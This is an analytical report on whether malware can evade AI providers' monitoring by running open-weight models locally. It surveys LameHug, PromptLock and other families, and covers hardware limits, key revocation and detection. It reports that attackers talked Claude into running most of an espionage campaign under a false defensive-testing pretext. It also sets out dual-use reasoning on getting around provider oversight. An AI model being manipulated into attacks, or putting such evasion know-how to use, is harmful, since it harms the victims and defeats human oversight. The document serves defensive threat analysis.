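# Whether local open-weight models let malware escape provider-side monitoring

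## What a model provider can see, and what running a model locally requires

Malware is software that works against the owner of the computer it runs on. It may steal files, encrypt them for ransom or give an outsider control of the machine. In 2025 security researchers began to report malware that sends requests to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, while it runs. In each of these requests, called runtime queries, the malware sends text to the model, gets code or a decision back, and acts on it.

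Malware that uses an AI model often calls a hosted one, which runs on a company's servers and is reached over the internet. The company, called the provider, can inspect requests and accounts for misuse and cut off offenders, a practice known as provider-side monitoring. With an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can download the parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model, and run it with no provider involved. Whether attackers will escape monitoring this way depends on how much the provider sees in the first place and on what it takes to run a model elsewhere.

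### Why malware would query a model

Conventional malware carries fixed code, which is fast and predictable, but defenders can learn to recognise it. Once an antivirus company has one copy, it can write a signature, a pattern that matches the same code on any other machine. The attacker can send new code over command and control (the channel attackers use to direct malware on a victim's machine), but defenders can then look for that traffic.

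Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware families that obtain malicious functions from a model on demand, so those functions never appear in the file that antivirus software scans. In principle, the model can also tailor the code to the infected machine. Google's first example from live operations is PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state group APT28 used against Ukraine. PROMPTSTEAL used a model to generate the commands for collecting system information and documents.

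It is unclear how much APT28 gained from this. Commands for copying documents are ordinary, so the programmers could have written them into the malware themselves, and PROMPTSTEAL ran the model's output without checking it. The benefit should be larger in open-ended post-exploitation (what an attacker does after gaining access, such as searching files and moving to other machines), where the right next step depends on the results of the last one.

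Attackers also use chatbots to help write malware in advance. A provider may detect that too, but the finished program no longer needs the provider, so running a local model would not help it avoid the provider's monitoring.

### What the provider sees

A program that queries a hosted model normally sends an API key, a secret string that identifies an account and can be revoked by the provider. The provider also receives the text of the request, the time, and the network address it came from, which may belong to the infected machine or to a relay. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These may contain prompts, responses and the output of automated classifiers, and are in addition to account, usage and billing data.

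The text of a request can reveal a lot. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, a 2026 paper, points out that malware relying on an outside model to analyse stolen documents has to send them to that model. Attackers can also reveal details by mistake. Google reports that an Iranian state group gave Gemini a script that still contained the domain name of the group's command-and-control server and the encryption key. Google Threat Intelligence Group used the mistake to disrupt the campaign. A person submitted that script, rather than malware querying the model at runtime, but malware that included such details in its requests would expose them from every machine it infected.

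A provider's mildest response is to refuse requests. Google strengthened its classifiers and Gemini's refusals after finding PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that sent the model requests to rewrite the program's own code. Revoking an API key is more drastic, because every copy of the malware that depends on the key immediately stops getting answers. The provider can also warn victims. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes how the company spent ten days in September 2025 banning accounts and notifying affected organisations after it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group with roughly 30 targets. Providers can also share indicators, the technical traces that let others recognise the same attack, as Anthropic (2025) did with the authorities in a cybercrime case.

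Providers do not necessarily detect and stop misuse quickly. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a backdoor that used an OpenAI service to store and relay commands. OpenAI disabled the key and the account only after Microsoft's incident responders shared what they had found on the victim's side, and by then the intruders had been inside for months. The case is an imperfect precedent because the backdoor never queried a model, so its messages could stay encrypted. A runtime query must reach the model in a form it can read, which means the provider can read it too.

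Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides a better test of the provider's speed. It describes criminals who stole a company's API key and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key appear under a genuine customer's name, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that such theft is hard to spot without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour.

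A provider also may not keep the requests it sees. Some business customers have zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and responses after processing them. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the safety checks compatible with zero data retention judged each interaction by itself. This matters because malware's pattern of activity shows only across many requests, while a single runtime query may look like ordinary system administration. For example, many legitimate users also ask for a command that lists the files on a Windows machine.

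For that reason, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its most capable models in June 2026, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Customers in regulated industries objected, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since worked on compromises. OpenAI's new system analyzes related interactions together but shows OpenAI staff only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's system sends the flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Hugging Face, a platform that passes requests on to other companies' servers, does not store request or response bodies, according to its *Security & Compliance*, and refers customers to each host's policy. A provider may therefore have a month of searchable logs or see each request only as it passes through.

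### The escape argument

In *Living Off the LLM*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States note that malware which depends on a remote API is vulnerable because the victim's defenders can block the connection. They argue that open-weight models are now good enough and compact enough to run on the victim's machine instead. In *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models*, Hortea, Romano and colleagues (2026) consider malware with a model embedded in it, which would need no outside connection after the break-in.

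Applied to provider-side monitoring, the argument goes like this:

1. Malware that queries a hosted model exposes its requests to a provider, which can recognise them and cut them off.
2. Providers do this often enough, and soon enough, that attackers want to avoid it.
3. Some open-weight models can do the work that malware needs from a model, and their trained-in refusals do not stop a determined attacker.
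4. The attacker can run such a model, at a usable speed, in a place where no provider sees the requests.
5. Running it there does not expose the attacker to somebody else instead, above all to the victim's own security staff.
6. Therefore attackers who want runtime queries will move to local inference (running the model on the infected machine or elsewhere inside the victim's network), and provider-side monitoring will lose sight of them.

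The second premise may not always hold. If a stolen key lasts three weeks and the job takes three days, the attacker has little reason to avoid provider-side monitoring. Attackers have less reason to escape monitoring when it works poorly.

The fourth and fifth premises are in tension because a bigger model does better work but is harder to move, slower to run and easier to notice. Security staff typically rely on endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records behaviour on an organisation's laptops, workstations and servers (its endpoints) and can block suspicious activity. Hortea and colleagues tested only models of 1.5 billion parameters or fewer because they wanted one that could load without triggering the victim's resource monitoring. They concluded that even these models are still too demanding for widespread use in malware.

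An attacker could avoid bringing a model by using one the victim has already installed. This is a form of living off the land, which means attacking with legitimate software already on the machine. But Oesch and colleagues stress that the attacker then cannot choose the model. The installed model may be weak or may refuse, or the machine may not have one.

### Open-weight does not mean local

PROMPTSTEAL used an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, but queried it through Hugging Face's API, probably with stolen keys, instead of running it on victims' computers. Its requests therefore passed through servers whose operators could have read or blocked them.

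A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over the copies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, says that after release, attackers could retrain the models to remove refusals, and OpenAI would have no way to add safeguards or "revoke access". A company that runs a copy on its own servers can still do both for that copy. Whether an attacker escapes monitoring therefore depends on where inference happens.

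| Where the model runs | Who outside the attacker's control can see the requests | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| A provider's servers | The provider | An account or a stolen key |
| A server that the attacker rents or hijacks | Possibly the hosting company, or the hijacked server's owner | Money, or a server that somebody left unguarded |
| The infected machine, using a model that the malware carries or downloads | The victim, if anyone looks | A model small enough to deliver and run |
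| The infected machine, using a model already there | The victim, especially if the model's software keeps logs | A victim with a suitable model |
| A compromised machine with a large GPU (the type of chip that runs models fastest) | That machine's owner | Access to such a machine, and a connection to it from the others |

A rented server lets the attacker avoid the model provider, but inference is local only when the GPU machine is inside the victim's own network. Malware that uses a rented server still has to connect to it over the internet, and defenders who learn the address can block it. Renting also costs money, and Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* observes that a payment method leaves a trail for investigators, which is one reason attackers steal keys or look for self-hosted model servers left open on the internet.

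### How much memory a model needs

To run at a reasonable speed, a model's parameters, or weights, have to fit in memory. The space they take is roughly

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish models at 16 bits per parameter. Quantization stores the parameters with fewer bits, often 4, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. At 4 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters shrinks from 16 GB to 4 GB, one with 1.5 billion takes 0.75 GB, and one with 32 billion takes 16 GB.

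Real files are somewhat larger because developers tend to keep some parts of the model at higher precision. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, has 20.9 billion parameters, of which 19.1 billion are stored at 4.25 bits and take up 10.2 GB. If the other 1.8 billion stay at 16 bits, they add 3.6 GB, and the total of 13.8 GB matches the published file size (12.8 GiB, a slightly larger unit). OpenAI says the model runs on systems with as little as 16 GB of memory. The larger gpt-oss-120b, with 117 billion parameters, needs a single GPU with 80 GB.

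A model needs working memory in addition to the memory that holds its weights, because it stores intermediate results for each token it reads or writes. A token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word. For gpt-oss-20b, the published design implies about 25 kilobytes per token at 16-bit precision, which is 0.2 GB for a text of 8,000 tokens and a little over 3 GB for the longest text the model accepts. Short queries at runtime would need little memory beyond the weights.

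### How fast it runs

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters every time) has to read the whole set of weights from memory. The arithmetic it then does is light, only about two operations per byte of weights by the estimate in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. This gives a simple ceiling:

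tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Bandwidth is the rate at which the processor can read from memory. On a laptop with a bandwidth of 100 GB/s, an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which takes up 4 GB, can generate at most 100 ÷ 4, or 25, tokens per second. At that rate, a 300-token script would take 12 seconds. The 1.5-billion-parameter model could generate up to 133 tokens per second and finish in about 2 seconds, while the 32-billion-parameter model, at about 6 per second, would need 48. Actual speeds are lower, and the model also has to process the request before answering.

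Some laptops have less than 100 GB/s of memory bandwidth. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a consumer machine with 50 GB/s running a 7-billion-parameter model that occupies 3.5 GB. That machine can generate at most 14 tokens per second.

Mixture-of-experts models partly avoid this limit. Much of their network consists of blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) explains that the machine then fetches only the selected experts from memory. gpt-oss-20b uses 4 of the 32 experts in each layer, or 3.6 billion active parameters per token out of 20.9 billion. At the same assumed precision as before, it reads about 3.7 GB per token instead of 13.8 GB, which raises the ceiling at 100 GB/s from 7 tokens per second to 27. The model is about as fast as a dense 8-billion-parameter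 model.

Using only some of the experts for each token makes the model faster but doesn't reduce the space it needs. The next token may require different experts, so all of them must stay available, and gpt-oss-20b still takes up its full 13.8 GB.

A model does not have to fit in memory to run, though. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026) ran a model in the 750-billion-parameter class on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory by keeping most of the experts on the internal disk and loading them as the router chose them. It produced 0.21 to 0.72 tokens per second, so the 300-token script would take about 7 to 24 minutes. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would fill about 375 GB of disk.

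*Cacheable by Design?* (2026) measured 0.44 tokens per second for a 235-billion-parameter model read from disk in the same way. Each token requires reading about 12 GB, so a usable 10 tokens per second would take 120 GB/s, about fifty times what the disk delivered. An attacker with days to spare might accept the slow speed, but downloading hundreds of gigabytes and reading constantly from disk would make the malware easier to notice.

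Models that reason at length before answering make all these waits longer. On competition mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b at its highest effort writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem, which takes over 12 minutes at 27 tokens per second. A request for a short command should need far less reasoning.

### What an ordinary business computer can hold

An office laptop typically has 16 GB of memory, though 8 GB is still common on older machines and better ones have 32 GB. It usually has no separate GPU, so graphics run on the main processor chip and share the laptop's memory. Two channels of DDR5-5600, a widespread type of laptop memory, deliver about 90 GB/s, so the 100 GB/s in the example above is reasonable for a recent machine but high for an old one. Workstations for engineers and designers often have a separate GPU with 8 to 24 GB of its own, much faster memory.

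More capable machines are coming. In June 2026, Nvidia announced its RTX Spark platform for laptops and small desktops, with 128 GB of memory and about 300 GB/s of memory bandwidth. A computer like that would have more than enough memory for gpt-oss-120b and could run a dense 32-billion-parameter model at up to 19 tokens per second. But it is a flagship product, and an attacker is limited to the hardware the victim already has.

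On a 16 GB laptop, the 1.5-billion-parameter model takes 0.75 GB of memory, about as much as a few busy browser tabs. An 8-billion-parameter model takes a quarter of the memory, which fits if the user doesn't have too much open. gpt-oss-20b takes nearly all of it, leaving too little for the operating system, which needs several gigabytes. PROMPTSTEAL's model has 32 billion parameters, and its weights alone would fill the laptop's memory at 4 bits. That may be enough to explain why APT28 ran inference on someone else's servers.

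## Malware that queries hosted models: LameHug, MalTerminal and later families

APT28 used the malware PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported it in July 2025 under the name LameHug. It is still the clearest case of malware querying a language model in a real attack. Researchers have since described several more families, most of them experiments. Together they give a fair idea of what an attacker would escape by running the model locally.

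### LameHug

According to CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), attackers used a hijacked email account to pose as a ministry official and write to Ukrainian government bodies. The emails carried a ZIP file that looked like a PDF appendix but contained the LameHug program. LameHug held fixed, plain-English requests for Windows commands. One was for commands to list the computer's hardware, running processes, services and network connections. Another was for commands to copy Office, PDF and text files from the user's Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders into a single folder. LameHug sent these requests to the open-weight Qwen model through Hugging Face, ran whatever commands came back, and uploaded the results to the attackers.

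LameHug's requests did not depend on anything it had found on the machine, so the model made no decisions about the attack. The model translated the same English descriptions into Windows commands on each infected computer. The wording of the commands could vary between runs, which makes it harder to write a signature for them, but the English descriptions stayed in the program.

CERT-UA linked the attack to APT28 with moderate confidence, while Google Threat Intelligence Group attributes it to APT28 without that qualification. Google also found newer LameHug samples with obfuscated code and a different command-and-control method, so APT28 evidently kept developing the malware.

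Some versions posed as an AI image generator. In a sample that the security company Splunk examined, the image generator also contacted Hugging Face, which gave the program an innocent reason to connect to that service.

*Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, from SentinelLABS, the research team at the security company SentinelOne, reports 284 different Hugging Face keys across the LameHug samples. The keys came from leaked credentials that surfaced in 2023. If any still worked when APT28 used them in 2025, neither their owners nor Hugging Face had revoked those keys in about two years.

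### MalTerminal, PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE

SentinelLABS found malware that probably predates LameHug. The malware, which it named MalTerminal, is a set of Windows programs and Python scripts that prompt OpenAI's GPT-4 to write either ransomware or a reverse shell (a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the victim's machine). MalTerminal sends its requests to a web address that OpenAI deprecated in early November 2023, so its author probably wrote it before then, more than a year and a half before LameHug appeared.

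SentinelLABS found no sign that anyone had deployed MalTerminal or tried to sell it. The same set of files included a simple malware scanner that also relied on GPT. MalTerminal may have been a proof of concept or a tool for authorised security tests.

PROMPTFLUX is designed to have Gemini rewrite its code so that antivirus signatures don't match it. Google identified the program in early June 2025, and one version contained instructions to rewrite the code every hour. But in samples that Google examined, the developer had disabled the self-update function, capped calls to Gemini, and logged the model's answers, as a programmer might during testing. In that state, PROMPTFLUX could not compromise a network or a device. The file names suggest a financially motivated criminal, though Google has not linked the program to any known group.

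HONESTCUE followed in September 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes it as a launcher that requests source code from Gemini for a small program that downloads and runs other malware. A single account submitted many slightly different versions to VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus products. Google suspects that one developer or a small group with modest skills made HONESTCUE, and that it was probably still a proof of concept.

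HONESTCUE is interesting mainly because its requests look ordinary. Google concedes that, out of context, they would be unlikely to count as malicious. Many legitimate programs, including most software updaters, download a file and open it, so a provider that judges each request by itself would probably not flag HONESTCUE's requests.

### PROMPTSPY and CLOSEDQUORUM

Later families give the model more to do. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group analysed PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that the security company ESET discovered. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a goal and a description of what is on the phone's screen, and Gemini returns the taps and swipes that should achieve the goal. Because the goal is separate from the rest of the prompt, Google thinks the developers intended PROMPTSPY for many different tasks.

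In September 2026, Cisco's research arm, Talos, described Windows malware called CLOSEDQUORUM. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026), the malware has four hosted models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) vote on each step from a fixed menu, which includes stealing data and making sure the malware survives a restart. DeepSeek's choice breaks ties. Because the models choose the next step, the attacker doesn't have to run a command-and-control server.

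Talos confirmed from the code that the voting works as designed, but its copy of CLOSEDQUORUM contained placeholder keys, so the researchers never saw the malware run from start to finish against a live target. According to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026), nobody has confirmed that attackers have used it.

The developers of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral also publish open-weight models, but CLOSEDQUORUM uses their hosted services. Size may be part of the reason, since the whole program takes up 16.4 MB and even a 1.5-billion-parameter model quantized to 4 bits would add 750 MB.

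| Malware | Hosted model it queries | Use in real operations | What the provider did, according to the researchers' accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, through Hugging Face | Yes, against Ukraine | No action mentioned |
| MalTerminal | GPT-4 | No sign of any | No action mentioned |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini | No, still in development | Google disabled the associated assets and strengthened its classifiers and the model |
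| HONESTCUE | Gemini | Probably a proof of concept | No specific action mentioned |
| PROMPTSPY | Gemini | Unclear | Google disabled the associated assets |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini | None confirmed | No action mentioned (the sample had no working keys) |

Google's November 2025 list includes another family that used AI in real operations, the credential stealer QUIETVAULT. It used AI tools already on the victim's machine to search for more secrets. The list also includes PromptLock, a university's ransomware prototype.

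No published account describes a provider discovering the malware through its request logs. CERT-UA's investigation began with emails, SentinelLABS and Talos searched files, and ESET found PROMPTSPY before Google analysed it. Google has access to both Gemini's traffic and VirusTotal's files, so it may have used both to find PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE, but the evidence it describes comes mostly from samples.

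This weakens the premise that providers catch runtime queries soon enough to worry attackers. But once somebody has found the malware, the provider can clearly cut off its access to the model.

### Hunting for keys and prompts

SentinelLABS looked for such malware by working out what it needs. A program that queries a hosted model needs access to the service and a prompt to send. The easy way to provide both is to store an API key and the prompt in the program.

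SentinelLABS started by searching for API keys. Some providers issue keys in a recognisable format, so the researchers wrote search rules for those formats and ran them over a year of files on VirusTotal. They found more than 7,000 files containing more than 6,000 different keys. Almost all the files were harmless software in which developers had left keys by mistake or through carelessness. About half of the files were Android apps.

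A key in a file is therefore weak evidence that the file is malicious. To narrow the search, SentinelLABS grouped files that shared keys and started with the files that contained the most keys, because known malware had carried spare ones. The search found MalTerminal, but sorting through the groups took a lot of time.

Searching for prompts worked better. SentinelLABS extracted text laid out like instructions to a model and had a language model score how malicious it seemed, so that researchers could read the highest-scoring prompts first. They found many hacking tools, including agents for breaking into networks and a program that inserts security flaws into working code. Many of these were tools for a person to use rather than malware that queries a model on a victim's machine.

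The method can only find malware that has been uploaded to VirusTotal. It will also miss scrambled prompts, and it may give low scores to harmless-looking ones like HONESTCUE's. But an analyst who has the file can see what the program does with the model's response, which the provider can't.

Talos has since built a similar tool, CAIRN, which analyzes information about files without downloading or running them. It looks for prompts, the web addresses of AI providers, code that coordinates the queries, and text meant to mislead AI-based malware scanners. Its lowest tier records only that a file contains AI-related text. The next tier requires a combination of traces that suggests the program uses a model. This is a sensible precaution, since SentinelLABS had turned up thousands of harmless files. CLOSEDQUORUM was the first result Talos published from CAIRN.

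### Why keys make malware brittle

SentinelLABS calls malware with stored keys adaptable but brittle, because revoking a key can disable every copy. LameHug's 284 keys would have kept it working if a few had failed, but anyone with the samples can extract all the keys and send them to Hugging Face, which could revoke them all at once.

PROMPTSPY is better protected against key revocation because its operators can send new Gemini keys to infected phones through a command-and-control channel. Revoking the old keys may therefore cause only a short interruption. However, PROMPTSPY depends on this channel, which defenders can look for and block.

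CLOSEDQUORUM, by contrast, doesn't rely on an attacker's server for commands, but this leaves the attacker with no obvious way to replace keys that stop working. Using four providers helps because the malware can continue if one of the services is unavailable, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). To shut it down completely, defenders would need the cooperation of companies in China, France and the United States, and some may respond faster than others.

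Providers can also break malware by accident when they retire an old model. PROMPTFLUX guards against this by requesting the newest stable version of a particular Gemini model. That keeps the requests working, but a new version may answer differently or refuse.

Local inference would remove these problems for the attacker, since nobody can revoke or retire a downloaded model. The escape argument is right on this point, and the advantage is largest for malware that must run for months without contact with its operators.

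### What defenders can still find when the model is local

Malware that runs a local model still needs prompts. Unless the attacker sends them over command and control, they have to be in the program, where a search can find them just as it would if the malware used a hosted model such as OpenAI's. SentinelLABS points out that even self-hosted models typically depend on standard software libraries, which leave recognisable traces. The model file, at 750 MB or more, is another trace.

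An attacker can hide stored prompts from a simple file search by scrambling them, as malware developers have long done with other revealing text. However, the program has to unscramble a prompt before the model can use it, so security software that inspects the program's memory as it runs has a chance to read the prompt.

The malware's actions also look the same wherever the model runs. To detect LameHug, Splunk's *Analytics Story* recommends flagging a chain of Windows tools that collect system information, together with bulk copying of files into one folder. A local Qwen model would produce the same kind of commands. McBroom (2026) argues more broadly in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* that existing behavioural detection stops AI-written code. McBroom works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells such detection, but the reasoning is sound for malware like LameHug, whose AI-written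 commands do nothing new.

A model that can identify the victim's security product and choose its actions accordingly may avoid the usual pattern of actions. LameHug could not do this because its requests were fixed.

### Operators' own sessions

Most of the hacker activity that providers see comes from hackers' own use of the models, not from malware. According to Google's May 2026 report, hackers mostly use language models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. They query the model from a computer they control, either by typing or through an agent harness, which is software that feeds the model information and carries out the actions it selects. The victim's machine doesn't have to contact the provider.

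The espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 worked this way. Its targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and Anthropic estimates that human operators stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign.

Claude's refusals did not prevent this. The operators convinced Claude that it was working for a cybersecurity firm on defensive tests, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Security firms do attack their clients' networks with permission, using much the same commands, so a model that sees only the conversation can't easily tell whether an attack is authorized.

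Anthropic's monitoring detected the suspicious activity in mid-September, and the company banned accounts over the next ten days. The group still broke into a small number of its targets, so the monitoring cut the campaign short but did not prevent it.

Afterwards, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, Anthropic added new classifiers and began developing tools for earlier detection. Its existing systems had evidently caught the campaign later than it wanted. Outsiders also can't tell from one detected campaign how many others went unnoticed.

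Even so, Anthropic had much more evidence than Hugging Face did with LameHug. A computer infected with LameHug sent Hugging Face a few fixed requests for ordinary Windows commands. The espionage group used Claude for whole intrusions against many organisations, and Anthropic could see from the group's accounts how the steps were connected.

Putting a local model inside the malware would not hide sessions like these, or an attacker's use of a hosted model to write the malware, including the code that runs the local model. The provider then has a chance to notice the project before there are any victims, and even if it notices late, it can still learn who is behind the malware and what it does.

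To hide their own sessions, operators have to run the open-weight model somewhere other than the victim's machine, such as on a rented server. There they can use a much larger model than a victim's laptop could run. They are still limited by money and the quality of the available models. *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google considers the cost of premium models and powerful computers one of the main barriers for attackers who want to use AI in their operations.

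### What providers have disabled

Google's reports suggest that it acts against operators more often than against malware. In February 2026 it described disabling the accounts and other assets of several state-backed groups, including the Iranian group APT42, which had used Gemini to develop hacking tools and research people it wanted to deceive. A Chinese group, UNC795, had used Gemini several days a week to fix its code and build new tools. Gemini refused to help it create capabilities that broke Google's rules.

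Google also shut down accounts behind Xanthorox, a criminal AI service whose sellers advertised it as a private, self-hosted model. Xanthorox actually passed its customers' requests to commercial models, including Gemini, so providers still received requests from criminals who had bought it to avoid them.

Google usually says that it "disabled the assets". These appear to be accounts and cloud projects, but Google typically doesn't say how many there were or how long the attackers had used them, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much disruption the bans caused.

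Attackers have started to plan for losing accounts. By May 2026, Google had seen one Chinese group try to automate registering premium accounts. Another used software that pools many Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind one connection, so that losing one account matters less and each provider sees only a fraction of the activity. Google suggests that providers look for the network traces of such pooling services.

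In the same report, Google describes criminals who planned a mass attack using a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped them find and exploit the flaw, but does not believe it was Gemini. Its evidence was the attack code, which had unusually tidy explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Google worked with the software's maker and may have stopped the attack before it began. It did this work without seeing the attackers' requests to the model, so this kind of defence doesn't depend on the provider's logs.

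In September 2026, Google reported that it had disabled the assets of a Chinese espionage group that was trying to build an automated hacking framework with Gemini. Another Chinese group switched between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex to write its attack code, so no single company would have seen all of its work. Google had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets.

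Google's November report covers exploit_agent, which Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* describes as a framework that compares software before and after a security update, works out what the update fixed, and builds an attack on machines that haven't installed it, all without human involvement. Google linked it to activity against French websites. *Google威脅情報報告*, an article in the Hong Kong newspaper am730, reports that Google again blocked misuse of Gemini and disabled accounts.

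One group in the September report already runs open-weight models, as the escape argument predicts, but on its victims' cloud systems rather than on an ordinary laptop. ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli news article, describes how the Chinese espionage group UNC6508 breaks into these systems and installs the models. The group sought intellectual property and AI research at North American academic, medical and defence institutions. According to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026), Google's researchers said this setup makes the activity harder to detect. The victim pays for the computing, and the group's requests bypass the monitoring on commercial APIs.

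## PromptLock: a ransomware prototype built around an open-weight model

In August 2025, the security company ESET reported ransomware (malware that encrypts files and demands payment) that used an open-weight model to write its code. The ransomware was a research prototype from New York University (NYU). In the researchers' experiments, the model ran on a separate server with two data-centre GPUs, though some news sites presented the ransomware as proof that hackers could escape provider-side monitoring by running a model locally.

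### How a prototype became news

According to The Hacker News (2025), somebody in the United States uploaded the program to VirusTotal on August 25. ESET (2025) found it there, named it PromptLock and called it the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET said PromptLock used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b "locally via the Ollama API". Ollama is a program that runs open-weight models and answers requests from other software, on the same machine or over a network.

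ESET suspected from the start that PromptLock was a proof of concept or unfinished, because it had not appeared in any attack and its function for destroying data seemed incomplete. ESET's *Threat Report H2 2025* (2025) mentions another clue. The program contained a bitcoin address belonging to Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous creator of bitcoin, which a real attacker would be unlikely to use for collecting ransoms.

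Some of the press coverage was less careful. Tom's Hardware said in the headline of *The first AI-powered ransomware has been discovered* that local AI let PromptLock "evade API tracking", which is the argument that local models let malware escape provider-side monitoring. Notebookcheck said there was no external API traffic to track, but then explained that attackers could connect to a model on an external server.

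On September 3, ESET added that the NYU researchers had contacted it about their prototype. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* reports that Md Raz, the doctoral student who led the work, said the team had uploaded the program during final testing and that no major antivirus product had flagged it. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the team had not clearly marked the upload as academic. The university says the program does not work outside the lab.

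### What the program did and what the model did

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed program that contains plain-English requests but no ready-made code for attacking files. The program sends each request to a model, runs the script that comes back and moves on to the next task. The model surveys the machine, picks out sensitive files, chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy them, and writes the scripts to do so. It also writes a ransom note that refers to the victim's files. After a script runs, the model reads its log and suggests a correction if something went wrong.

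The model had much more to do in the NYU program than in LameHug, which sent fixed requests, because the NYU program's later requests included what its earlier scripts had found.

The researchers, playing the attacker, chose open-weight models partly to avoid provider-side monitoring, since hosted providers block requests related to ransomware and may revoke the API key or suspend the account. They also chose them because anyone with suitable hardware can download such a model and repeat the attack without a provider.

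### How well it worked

The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b against three kinds of target machine: a Windows PC, a company server and a Raspberry Pi standing in for an industrial controller (a computer that runs machinery). They did ten runs on each kind. Each machine held 200 to 500 files, including ten sensitive ones the researchers had planted.

| Result | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
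|---|---|---|
| Files found by the scan | 98% | 98% |
| Planted sensitive files identified | 63% | 69% |
| Runs that extracted the contents of sensitive files | 90% to 100%, depending on the victim | 10% to 40% |
| Runs that stole files from the PC | 50% | 70% |
| Runs that encrypted files on the server | 80% | 90% |
| Runs that destroyed files on the controller | 90% | 100% |
| Working encryption scripts that followed the cipher's specification | 1 of 8 | All |

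The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did worse at extracting file contents because it often refused. The researchers used no jailbreaks (requests designed to defeat a model's safety training), and the model treated a request to print private files as suspicious. But the program continued with the next task after a refusal. In one run, the model refused to read the sensitive files and then wrote the code that encrypted nine of them.

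The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, refused less often but made more mistakes. In seven of the eight runs where its encryption script ran successfully, the script did not follow the cipher's specification. The researchers say an attacker could usually adjust the decryption tool to match, but in rare cases the files would be unrecoverable. A criminal who wants victims to pay must be able to restore their files, so the model was not reliable enough for ransomware without a person checking its work.

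Both models were weakest on the industrial controller, where they identified fewer than half of the planted files. Yet the paper reports 100% success for gpt-oss-120b at that task there, even though it defines success as finding all ten files. The summary figure must be based on a looser standard than the one stated, so the file-by-file figures in the table are a better guide.

Choosing what to do with the files was easier. The models had three options, and in all but one run they picked only the one the researchers considered right for the machine: stealing files from the PC, encrypting them on the server and destroying them on the controller. Because there were so few options, the results are weak evidence of how a model would plan an open-ended attack.

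A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, which Raz and colleagues price at $0.70 on OpenAI's hosted GPT-5. That is $30 per million tokens, about three times GPT-5's list price for output at the time, so the real cost was probably lower. Either amount is tiny compared with a ransom, so the main attraction of running a private model is avoiding bans rather than saving on API fees.

### What "local" meant

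The model ran through Ollama on a server with a 64-core processor, 500 GB of memory and two Nvidia L40 GPUs with 45 GB each. The simulated victims ran on a separate machine, connected to the server by a local network. The researchers say that in a real attack, the model could run on the attacker's command-and-control server, and the infected machine could reach it over the internet.

ESET's early wording made it easy to miss that PromptLock need not run its model on the infected device. A press release from ESET (2025) said the malware "runs a locally accessible AI language model" but also that it accessed the model through an API, which served the scripts to the infected device. ESET later clarified that PromptLock does not download the model, and that the attacker can instead connect the victim's network to a server that runs it. ESET's later threat report describes the main program as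 communicating with "the server running the AI model".

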